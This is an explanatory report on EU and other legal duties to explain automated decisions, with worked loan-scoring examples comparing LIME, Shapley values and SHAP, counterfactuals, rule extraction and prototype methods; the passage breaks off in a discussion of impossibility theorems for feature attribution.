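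The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain why the main parameters of a recommender system matter as much as they do. This may be hard when a model chose the parameters. For example, a system might recommend articles partly by how fast people type, because typing speed happens to predict what they read. Maxwell and Dumas ask whether such a correlation counts as a reason or whether there must be some logical connection, and they leave the question to regulators and the courts.

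The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the platform-to-business regulation among the laws that the pending data package would repeal. Meanwhile, an EU directive adopted in 2024 entitles people who work through platforms to know the main parameters of the systems that manage them, and to receive written reasons if a platform suspends their account or refuses to pay them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

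Article 50 of the AI Act deals with a more basic lack of information, when people don't know that AI is involved. It has applied since 2 August 2026 and contains four main duties:

- Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect.
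- Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data must inform the people exposed to them.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility.

Providers whose generative systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output. According to the law firm Reed Smith, nobody has to go back and label material generated before 2 August. None of these duties requires anyone to give reasons. If the loan applicant deals with a chatbot, she must be able to tell that it is one, but Article 50 doesn't require the bank to tell her if software scores her application in the background. Another article of the Act will require deployers to tell her, but only from December 2027.

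### Controlling performance

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the deployer instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits, and help staff interpret its output. CERRE compares the Act's documentation to the leaflet that comes with a medicine. The instructions could warn the bank that its model is unreliable for self-employed people, but they would not explain a particular refusal.

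Article 13 is among the postponed duties, and it won't apply to older systems whose design hasn't changed. Until December 2027, a bank that buys a credit model has to obtain this information through its contract with the supplier.

The Omnibus makes it easier to check for discrimination, which often requires ethnicity or other sensitive data that the GDPR restricts. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, in exceptional cases where using the data is strictly necessary.

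Regulators need information too. Article 77 of the AI Act, as amended, allows a body that enforces equality law to obtain documents about an AI system from the authority that supervises the market, which must ask the provider or deployer for them if necessary. But this power covers only documents created or kept under the Act. The main documentation duties have not started, so there may be little to hand over before 2027.

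### Evaluating single results

Staff who act on a system's output sometimes need to know the reasons for it first. Maxwell and Dumas give the example of a bank officer who must understand why a system has flagged a customer for possible money laundering before reporting the customer to the authorities. Article 14 of the AI Act, also postponed, will require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly. It doesn't expressly require an explanation of each result, but Maxwell and Dumas expect the people overseeing a system will often need one.

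The Court of Justice has gone further for systems that search airline passengers' data for signs of terrorism. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), it required these systems to use criteria fixed in advance, partly so that officials could spot false alarms and discrimination, and passengers could challenge decisions in court. The ruling excludes systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention or review. CERRE reads it as a ban on machine learning in this field, but a model that officials approved and then left unchanged might be lawful under the ruling's narrower wording. But the Court also observed that the opacity of AI can make it impossible to know why a program flagged someone, and leaving an opaque model unchanged doesn't solve that problem.

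### Openness in public administration

For the first four purposes, explanations are a means to something else. Openness in public administration comes closer to being owed for its own sake, because the right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires authorities to give reasons for their decisions.

French law is especially demanding. If a public body uses an algorithm in a decision about someone, that person can ask how much the algorithm contributed, what data it used and where the data came from, what operations it performed, and which parameters and weights it applied to their case. CERRE points out that the body must disclose all the parameters, not just the main ones, and that the duty to disclose applies even if an official made the final decision.

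The authority could easily satisfy these rules with a table of points but not with a neural network of millions of weights, because it must also make the information intelligible. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that public bodies may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and validation.

The main duties, as they stand in December 2026, are:

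| Law | Who must inform whom | About what | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation making an automated decision → decision subject | The logic involved | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider → deployer | Purpose, accuracy, limits and interpretation | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Provider or deployer → people who encounter AI or its output | That AI is involved | Yes |
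| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer → decision subject | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally yes, but probably no effect before December 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender → applicant | The principal reasons for refusal | Yes |
| French administrative code | Public body → decision subject | Data, parameters, weights and operations | Yes |

### Who holds the evidence?

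The law may require a bank to give an applicant an explanation that the bank can't produce. Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that EU law increasingly makes clear which organisation must explain a decision, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence to do so. A bank's decision may depend on its own rules, a supplier's software, another company's model and a cloud service. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds that shaped the result.

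Suppose the bank refuses a loan in March, the supplier updates the model in June, and the applicant asks for an explanation in September. The bank can run her application through the new model, but even a perfectly accurate explanation of that model's output won't show why the bank refused her in March.

The SCHUFA ruling narrows this gap by placing a duty on the agency that calculated the score, at least where the lender relies heavily on it. The AI Act will help by requiring high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep the logs they control, usually for at least six months. It will also require companies that supply components for a high-risk system to give its provider the necessary information and technical access. The Omnibus added fines for suppliers that don't.

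But the Omnibus postponed these record-keeping and information duties along with the others. The bank already has to explain automated decisions under the GDPR, while its suppliers don't yet have to keep or share all the evidence. Until they do, the bank would be wise to require version records and access to old models in its contracts.

### Can explanations do the work of legal reasons?

Even with complete records, explanations may not achieve what lawmakers want from them. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, argue that regulators have borrowed the practice of giving reasons from law without noticing what makes it work. Their argument runs as follows:

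1. In law, giving reasons has four functions: it makes decisions better and fairer, it helps people exercise rights such as appeal, it respects the autonomy of both sides, and it strengthens the decision-maker's authority.
2. It does this largely by influencing a human decision-maker, who thinks more carefully when she knows she must justify herself and cares what colleagues or a higher court will think.
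3. A machine learning system feels no such pressure, and a separate method usually produces the explanation after the system has given its output.
4. So explanations to the people affected largely fail at the first three functions. They succeed at the fourth, which is dangerous because they can make even a bad decision look legitimate.

The law requires the bank, not its software, to give reasons. People at the bank choose the model, approve the factors and answer complaints, and they may choose differently if they know they will have to explain the decisions. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that explanations might influence designers and deployers, but think the effect is probably small. Banks' reluctance to adopt opaque money-laundering detectors suggests that the need for explanations can affect which system an organisation uses, but it is not evidence that the organisation's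 decisions improve.

On appeals, they complain that current methods give experts a clue to investigate rather than an explanation the applicant can use. Most people would struggle with a chart of feature attributions, but the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires an intelligible explanation, and many people could understand a counterfactual one. It is harder to answer their point that the bank and the applicant have opposing interests. This gives the bank a reason to choose whichever explanation is hardest to dispute, and some methods can be manipulated.

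Explanations can also give decisions false legitimacy. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They also cite a survey of research up to 2017, which found growing interest in explanations that persuade people or increase their trust, while interest in explaining how systems work had levelled off or declined. A regulator can easily check whether the bank sent a letter giving reasons, but needs access to the model and its records to check whether those were the real reasons.

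The argument is therefore strongest against explanations that software generates and nobody at the bank vouches for. It is weaker against a duty to give reasons when an employee must be able to defend them and reverse the decision if they are wrong. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that they offer no alternative way to protect people from the risks of AI.

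## How do the main explanation methods work?

An employee who has to vouch for an explanation needs to know how the software produced it, because different methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. A small invented model makes this easier to see. The bank gives each applicant a score:

score = 0.05 × income in £1,000s − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.1 × years in current job

The bank approves applicants who score 1.5 or above. The applicant earns £30,000, has missed one payment and has been in her job for two years. Her score is 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the bank refuses her. The average applicant earns £40,000, has missed 0.5 payments, has been in their job for five years and scores 2.1.

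A simple linear model doesn't need a separate explanation method, because people can read its formula. That makes it a good test of such methods, since we know the right answer. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) likewise argue that if a method can't explain a simple linear model, there is little reason to trust it on a neural network.

The methods also answer different questions, as Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, emphasises. The table gives the main question for each.

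| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| LIME | How does the score respond to changes in this applicant's details? |
| Shapley values and SHAP | How much did each detail move her score away from a reference score? |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have had to be different for the bank to approve the loan? |
| Rule extraction | What general rules come close to the model's behaviour? |
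| Prototypes | Which past cases resemble hers, or are typical? |

### LIME: a simple model around one case

A short piece of a curve looks almost straight. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) relies on the same idea: a complicated model may behave simply in the region around one applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which works in four steps:

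1. Create many variations of the applicant's details.
2. Run each variation through the bank's model and record the score.
3. Give more weight to the variations that are most like the applicant.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to these weighted scores, and report its weights as the explanation.

Formally, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

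Here z is a variation, f(z) is the bank's score for it and g(z) is the simple model's estimate. Ω(g) penalizes complexity and can limit the number of features in the explanation. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the variation and the applicant x. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Suppose LIME produces these cases:

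| Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| £34,000 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| £30,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| £30,000 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |

An extra £4,000 adds 0.2, or 0.05 per £1,000. Another missed payment subtracts 0.8, and two more years add 0.2, or 0.1 a year. Without a complexity penalty, the linear fit therefore recovers the bank's weights exactly. The closeness weights make no difference here because one linear formula fits every case perfectly.

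The standard software for tables instead sorts each feature into ranges, by default four with equal numbers of people, and reports the effect of being in the applicant's range rather than the others, as Garreau and von Luxburg explain. Suppose the average incomes in the four ranges are £20,000, £30,000, £45,000 and £65,000, and the applicant is in the second. The average of the other three is about £43,300, so LIME gives her income a weight of 0.05 × (30 − 43.3) = −0.67. Everyone else in her range gets the same weight for income.

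This can hide an important feature. If the average in someone's range equals the average of the other ranges, income gets a weight of zero no matter how much the model relies on it. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear model of ten features and a case near the middle of the data. When they used five ranges instead of four, all ten weights fell to nearly zero, although the model and the case were the same.

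When a model isn't linear, LIME's explanation also depends on how wide an area it covers. Suppose the bank subtracts another 0.6 from the score of anyone who earns less than £35,000 and has at least one missed payment, which lowers the applicant's score to 0.3. If we vary her income only between £26,000 and £34,000, a linear fit still gives a weight of 0.05 per £1,000. If we vary it evenly between £10,000 and £50,000, the fit includes the jump at £35,000 and gives about 0.07.

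The direction of an effect can also change with the range over which the explanation is fitted. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) drew several straight lines through the same point on a curve, each fitted over a different range, and some sloped up while others sloped down. They compare choosing a range to giving directions to a driver who wants to go north. For a short trip you can point north, but for a long one the best route may start in another direction. Garreau and von Luxburg found that changing the bandwidth on wine data similarly turned a feature's effect from positive to negative. They think the default bandwidth is large enough to avoid most of this problem.

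Correlated features are a problem because the standard software varies each one independently. It may generate imaginary people with a school-leaver's salary and thirty years in the same job. The bank's model scores these people, and their scores affect the explanation, even though the bank will never meet anyone like them.

LIME can still reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a model that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism. The model was 94% accurate on messages held back from training, but LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Developers of such a model would have good reason to distrust its accuracy figure.

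LIME's weights describe how the score changes, but they don't show the decision itself or that the applicant is 0.6 below the threshold. The weights also have different units, so she can't tell from −0.8 per missed payment and 0.05 per £1,000 which factor mattered more.

### Shapley values: sharing out a difference

Shapley values measure every feature's contribution in the same unit, points of the model's score. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the people who produced it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find one employee's share, we calculate how much profit rises when she joins each possible group of colleagues, and take a weighted average.

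In a loan decision, the features take the place of the employees and the score takes the place of the profit. The Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features other than i, and n is the total number of features. v(S) is the score when we know only the features in S. The second bracket is the change in score from adding feature i to S. The first bracket weights each set so that the result equals the average change over every possible order of adding the features.

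We can start with the average applicant's score of 2.1 and replace the average details with the real applicant's, one at a time. Changing the income from £40,000 to £30,000 lowers the score to 1.6. Changing the missed payments from 0.5 to 1 lowers it to 1.2, and changing the years from five to two lowers it to 0.9. In a linear model the order doesn't matter, so each contribution is just the weight times the difference from the average:

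| Feature | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.05 × (30 − 40) | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 × (1 − 0.5) | −0.4 |
| Years in job | 0.1 × (2 − 5) | −0.3 |
| Total | 0.9 − 2.1 | −1.2 |

Income has the largest contribution, but telling the applicant that it was the main obstacle could mislead her. If she had the average income and nothing else changed, she would score 1.4 and the bank would still refuse her, whereas with no missed payments she would score 1.7 and get the loan.

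The calculation is correct. The Shapley values compare her with the average applicant, who has 0.5 missed payments, so they count only half of the 0.8 points she lost for the missed payment. They also don't take the threshold into account. They explain why her score is 1.2 below average, but she needs only 0.6 more to be approved.

### What SHAP adds

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a widely used family of methods on Shapley values and called it SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Their argument for it starts from three properties that an attribution should have:

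- The contributions and the reference score should add up to the model's actual score.
- A feature that is missing from the input should get no contribution.
- If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its contribution should not fall.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" (2017) proved that among methods that explain a prediction by adding up each feature's contribution, only Shapley values have three properties: the contributions and a baseline add up to the prediction, missing features contribute nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee the first or the third.

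An exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. Three features have only eight possible sets, but thirty have more than a billion. One of Lundberg and Lee's solutions, Kernel SHAP, scores a sample of these sets and fits a weighted linear model to the results, much as LIME does. Instead of measuring closeness, it weights each set by its size:

weight of S = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

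C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. With three features, every set of one or two features gets a weight of one third. The empty and complete sets get infinite weight, which forces the contributions to add up exactly. Much faster methods exist for particular kinds of model, including decision trees.

When the model isn't linear, the order of adding features starts to matter. Take the bank's extra penalty of 0.6 for a low income combined with a missed payment. Neither feature triggers it alone, so whichever we add second gets all the blame:

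| Order | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Missed payments first | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Average | −0.8 | −0.7 |

Years in the job contribute −0.3 in every order. The three averages add up to −1.8, which correctly takes the score from 2.1 to 0.3, but they don't show the penalty for the combination. Someone who saw only the −0.8 and −0.7 might assume that the two features had separate effects.

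### Compared with whom?

Shapley values depend on a reference point, or baseline. The next table uses the original formula to compare the same applicant with three baselines. On average, the narrowly approved group earns £32,000, has 0.25 missed payments and has spent two years in the job.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Missed payments | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
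| Average narrowly approved applicant | 1.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Zero for every feature | 0 | +1.5 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

Her income is the main reason against her in the first row, a minor one in the second, and the strongest point in her favour in the third. All three rows are correct, so a bank could choose the one that puts its preferred reason at the top of the letter, much as American lenders may choose their comparison group.

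A baseline of zero is especially risky because zero can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. Being male contributes nothing to a man's result if men are coded as 0, but contributes −10 if they are coded as 1, although the model makes the same prediction in both cases.

One alternative is to compare the applicant with many real applicants instead of a single one, and average the contributions. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that for a linear model, this gives the same result as using the average applicant. The results may differ for other models. With the penalty, the contributions would change because some of the real applicants would already have a low income and a missed payment.

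### Correlated features and the meaning of "missing"

To calculate v(S), the software has to fill in the features that are not in S, which it commonly does in one of two ways. Marginal Shapley values take the missing features from applicants in general, while conditional Shapley values take them from applicants who resemble this one in the features in S. For example, if we know that someone has been in her job for two years, the conditional method fills in an income typical of people with two years in the job.

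The choice can decide whether an unused feature gets any blame. Suppose the bank removes years in the job from its formula but keeps the other weights. People with two years in the job earn £34,000 on average, compared with £40,000 for everyone, and missed payments are unrelated to both. The marginal method gives income −0.5 and years in the job zero. The conditional method works as follows:

1. If we add years first, the expected income falls by £6,000 and the expected score by 0.3. Adding her actual income then lowers the score by another 0.2.
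2. If we add income first, the score falls by 0.5. Adding years then changes nothing.
3. On average, income gets −0.35 and years in the job −0.15.

Years in the job now seem to count against her, although the model doesn't use them. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn that this could mislead someone checking a model for fairness. In their demonstration on records of 442 people with diabetes, a linear model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional method also assigned contributions to the other seven.

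The marginal method shows what the formula uses, which helps engineers find faults in it. But like LIME, it can score combinations of details that no real person has. The conditional method avoids most of these combinations and can reveal that a feature stands in for something else. If the bank removed ethnicity but kept postcode, a conditional contribution for ethnicity could show the bank that postcode contains some of the same information. Chen and colleagues think both methods are useful for this reason. A third option is to specify which features cause which, but people rarely know enough to do that.

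Conditional values are also harder to calculate, because the bank may have no earlier applicants who match on several details at once. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if the software accepts only exact matches and every one of the applicant's details is unique in the data, the first feature it adds identifies her completely and gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders would then give each of her three features −0.4, whatever weights the bank used. In practice the software has to estimate from similar people, and the result depends on how it does so.

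Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but often approximated them by assuming that features were independent, which gives marginal values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while Chen and colleagues found both in common use. Readers of a report that mentions only "SHAP values" therefore can't tell which version was used, and they need to know. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this variety makes the uniqueness proof meaningless. That is a little strong, because the proof still holds once someone has defined v(S), although the bank can't use it to choose a definition.

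### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that works

A counterfactual explanation starts from the decision the applicant wanted and works backwards. Wachter and colleagues set this up as a search for the closest case x′ that would get the desired score y′:

minimise λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large if the new case's score is far from the desired score, and the second is the distance between the new case and the applicant's real details. The software increases λ until the new score is close enough to the desired one.

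The distance needs a common scale, because £1,000 of income and one year in a job are not comparable. Wachter and colleagues suggest:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical distance between people's values and the middle value. A change therefore counts as small if people often differ by that much. Suppose the deviations are £10,000 for income, 0.5 for missed payments and three years for time in the job. The applicant needs another 0.6 points, and there are three ways to get them by changing one detail:

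| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £42,000 | 1.5 | 12 / 10 = 1.2 |
| No missed payments | 1.7 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |
| Eight years in the job | 1.5 | 6 / 3 = 2 |

The income counterfactual is the closest, so a letter with only one counterfactual would tell her to earn £42,000. If the deviation for income were £5,000, the income counterfactual would have a distance of 2.4 and be the furthest. The formula also fails if more than half of applicants have no missed payments, because the deviation for missed payments is then zero and the software can't divide by it.

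The search may also produce impossible values. The exact solution for missed payments is 0.25, but nobody can miss a quarter of a payment. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test and race. The data recorded race as 0 for white students and 1 for Black students, but the first search produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They corrected this by trying 0 and 1 separately and keeping the closer solution.

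For both Black students in the examples, the corrected counterfactual changed the student's race to white, which was evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

Non-linearity affects counterfactuals differently than it affects Shapley values. With the extra penalty of 0.6, the applicant would still get the loan with an income of £42,000 or no missed payments, because either change also removes the penalty. But she would need 14 years in the job instead of eight. In more complicated models, the search may stop at a counterfactual that is not the closest, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points, which can also produce a useful variety of suggestions. In images, people can often barely see the smallest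 change, so it doesn't explain the result to them.

Correlation between features is a bigger practical problem, because the formula changes some details and leaves the others fixed. Suppose the applicant finds a new job that pays £42,000. Her years in the job fall to zero, so her score is 2.1 − 0.8 = 1.3 and the bank refuses her again. She would have needed £46,000 to be approved. Wachter and colleagues accept that their method treats features as independent, and suggest also calculating combined changes, such as a new income together with a new career.

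They defend the simpler version partly because it helps people find mistakes in their records. If the bank has recorded a payment as missed when the applicant paid it, she can see from "no missed payments" exactly what to correct. If the record is right, she can't go back and make the payment, and she can't learn from the letter how long it will count against her. A counterfactual also leaves out everything it doesn't change. A letter that mentions only income would be true, but the applicant would not learn that her missed payment had lowered her score by 0.8 points.

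### Rule extraction: a simpler copy of the whole model

The methods so far explain one decision at a time. Rule extraction tries to describe the whole model with a list of rules or a small decision tree. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) separates methods that examine the connections inside a network from those that use only its inputs and outputs. An early example of the second kind is TREPAN, by Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It works roughly like this:

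1. Take a set of applicants and label each one with the model's decision, ignoring whether they actually repaid.
2. Find the question that best separates the approvals from the refusals, and split the applicants by their answers.
3. If a branch contains too few applicants, invent more and ask the model to decide on them.
4. Next, split the branch that would most improve the match with the model, and stop when the tree reaches a chosen size.

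The third step gives TREPAN an advantage over ordinary decision trees, which run out of data as they grow. *X-TREPAN* (2015) points out that the trained network can supply as many new answers as the tree needs. The tree's questions can also take the form "at least two of these three", which keeps it smaller.

The standard test of the result is its fidelity:

fidelity = cases where the rules and the model agree / all cases tested

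Suppose the method produces these rules for the bank's original formula: approve people with no missed payments if they earn at least £20,000, approve people with one missed payment if they earn at least £36,000, and refuse everyone else. If the rules match the model for 90 of 100 new applicants, their fidelity is 90%. Fidelity measures agreement with the model, not accuracy, so rules with 100% fidelity would reproduce all of the model's mistakes.

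These rules are right for people with one missed payment and five years in the job, but they leave out time in the job. The applicant might conclude from them that she needs an income of £36,000. With two years in the job, she would score only 1.2 at that income, and the bank would refuse her. A summary with high overall fidelity can therefore mislead people near the threshold, who are the most likely to act on it.

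Fidelity also varies between datasets. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) extracted trees from neural networks and measured how well the two agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.956 for breast cancer data, but 0.842 for a prostate cancer dataset with only 97 patients. *NN2Rules* (2022) also measured fidelity on the cases the network got wrong, which is sensible because engineers often want an explanation when the model has made a mistake.

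A tree can easily represent some non-linear effects, such as the bank's extra penalty, which is already a rule about income and missed payments. It has more trouble with the original formula, where a little more income can make up for a little less time in the job. It has to approximate this gradual trade-off with a series of steps, and each step makes the tree longer. If features are correlated and the method invents applicants, it may use up branches on kinds of people who don't exist. The finished rules don't show how close anyone came to a different decision, and they leave out exceptions that would have made the list too long.

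### Prototypes: explaining with examples

An employee could also explain the refusal by showing how the model treated similar people. The simplest method measures the distance between the applicant and each past case, then picks the nearest ones. These might be her three closest matches:

| Past applicant | Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £32,000 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | Refused |
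| B | £29,000 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 | Refused |
| C | £31,000 | 0 | 2 | 1.75 | Approved |

The comparison suggests, correctly, that the missed payment made the difference. But the employee has to work that out herself, and with thirty features instead of three she could easily pick the wrong one.

Another approach is to choose a few prototypes that represent all the past cases. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, do this with a method called MMD-critic. It looks for the set of prototypes with the smallest maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the data:

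MMD² = average k(p, p′) − 2 × average k(p, x) + average k(x, x′)

The function k measures how similar two cases are, p and p′ are prototypes, and x and x′ are cases from the full data. The first term penalises prototypes that resemble each other, so that they don't all come from the same large group. The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many cases. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) explains that the search starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the case that reduces MMD² the most.

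Suppose the bank has ten past applicants: seven long-serving employees and three people who have just started work. Let k be 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise. The average similarity in the full data is then 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. These are the results for different sets of prototypes:

| Prototypes | MMD² |
|---|---|
| One long-serving employee | 1 − 1.4 + 0.58 = 0.18 |
| One new starter | 1 − 0.6 + 0.58 = 0.98 |
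| Two long-serving employees | 1 − 1.4 + 0.58 = 0.18 |
| One of each | 0.5 − 1 + 0.58 = 0.08 |

The method first picks a long-serving employee, who represents the larger group. A second long-serving employee would add nothing, so it picks a new employee next.

Kim and colleagues argue that prototypes alone are rarely enough, because people may assume that every case resembles a prototype. Their method therefore also selects criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. At the bank, one criticism might be a self-employed person with a high income and several missed payments. Staff who saw this case would be warned that the two typical applicants don't represent everybody.

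Real past cases don't combine correlated features in impossible ways, because their details did occur together. But the software chooses examples using a measure of similarity that may have little to do with how the model works. With the extra penalty, two people with one missed payment who earn £34,000 and £36,000 look almost identical, yet their scores differ by 0.7. Prototypes chosen from the data alone also describe the bank's applicants rather than its model, so they would stay the same even if the bank reversed every decision.

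## Which explanation method suits which purpose?

The bank can now produce several different accounts of one refusal, all of them correct as far as they go. To choose among them, it has to decide what the explanation is for. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, builds a framework on the principle that people ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers their end. An explanation method is a means, and three questions specify the end:

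- Topic: what should the explanation cover, such as one decision or the workings of the whole model?
- Stakeholder: who will receive it?
- Goal: what should that person be able to do with it?

The right method depends on the stakeholder's goal as well as who she is, because an applicant with an interest in machine learning may ask both why the bank refused her and how its model works. Buchholz thinks a counterfactual explanation suits an applicant who wants to contest a decision, but not one who wants a better result next time, because the method doesn't account for how one change in her life causes others. Buchholz also doubts that LIME explains much to the many users who lack the mathematics to interpret a local linear approximation, although its inventors hoped it would help users decide whether to trust a model.

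The principle that a method should suit its purpose is close to a truism, but it is useful because it makes people state the purpose before they choose the software. Buchholz complains that the GDPR and the draft AI Act did not describe their purposes precisely enough to guide that choice. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) similarly argues that nobody can enforce a rule demanding "full explainability" unless it states how much error an explanation may contain. Finding out whether a method achieves its purpose takes evidence about that method, which the means-end account can't supply.

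### Can a scoring scheme choose the method?

Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, try to do the matching with arithmetic. They rate each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, then combine the ratings into scores for three groups:

compliance = 0.6 × auditability + 0.4 × traceability

users = 0.6 × comprehensibility + 0.4 × actionability

developers = 0.5 × fidelity + 0.4 × ease of debugging + 0.1 × efficiency

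SHAP's seven ratings, in the order of the formulas, are 3, 4, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 4. Its compliance score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4, its user score is 3.0, and its developer score is 0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9. The published developer score is 4.7, which doesn't match the formula. Counterfactuals have ratings of 2, 3, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3, which give scores of 2.4 for compliance, 5.0 for users and 3.5 for developers.

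| Method | Compliance | Users | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.4 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| LIME | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Rule extraction | 5.0 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Prototypes | 2.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

Mestre and colleagues apply the scheme to software that blocks suspicious card payments. Because the software acts without prior human approval, they raise the compliance scores by 15% and the user scores by 10%, up to a maximum of 5. They give compliance and users a weight of 0.4 each and developers 0.2. The weighted scores are 3.90 for rule extraction, 3.86 for SHAP and 3.80 for counterfactuals. After also considering speed, they recommend SHAP for every payment, counterfactuals for disputed ones, and a weekly set of extracted rules for auditors.

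That is a reasonable division of labour, but the scores do little to support it. If counterfactuals scored 4 instead of 3 for traceability, their total would rise to 3.99 and they would come first. The ratings are the researchers' own synthesis of the literature and expert judgement, and other experts disagree with them. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) recommends LIME and SHAP for developers and auditors but not for the people affected, although LIME scores 4.0 for users here.

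Mestre and colleagues call the fraud case a validation because it led to much the same advice as an earlier case about employees leaving their jobs. But they used the same formulas and ratings in both cases, so similar advice was almost guaranteed. They collected no new data, tested no explanations on users, and based the fraud case on a typical system instead of a particular one. They accept that user studies are still needed. Until someone does them, a bank can use the seven properties as a checklist but shouldn't rely on the totals.

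### Finding faults in a model

Engineers often want to know whether a model relies on something it should ignore. Feature attributions can help. For example, LIME showed that a text classifier depended on words from message headers. SHAP gets top scores for fidelity and debugging in the scoring scheme, but a mathematical result casts doubt on them.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies questions about a model's behaviour near a particular case, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise this applicant's score. Its main theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the baseline score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the contribution it would get on its own. SHAP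 has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which follows a path from the baseline to the case and adds up the model's slope along the way.

An invented model with only one feature shows the difficulty. Suppose the baseline is an income of £40,000, and the applicant earns £30,000.

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| £32,000 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
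| £40,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A complete method must give her income a contribution of 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0 in both models. Nobody could tell from that number that a rise of £2,000 would help her under model A but harm her under model B.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. It assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the models under consideration are flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks usually meet this condition. Then any test that relies only on the attributions satisfies:

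specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

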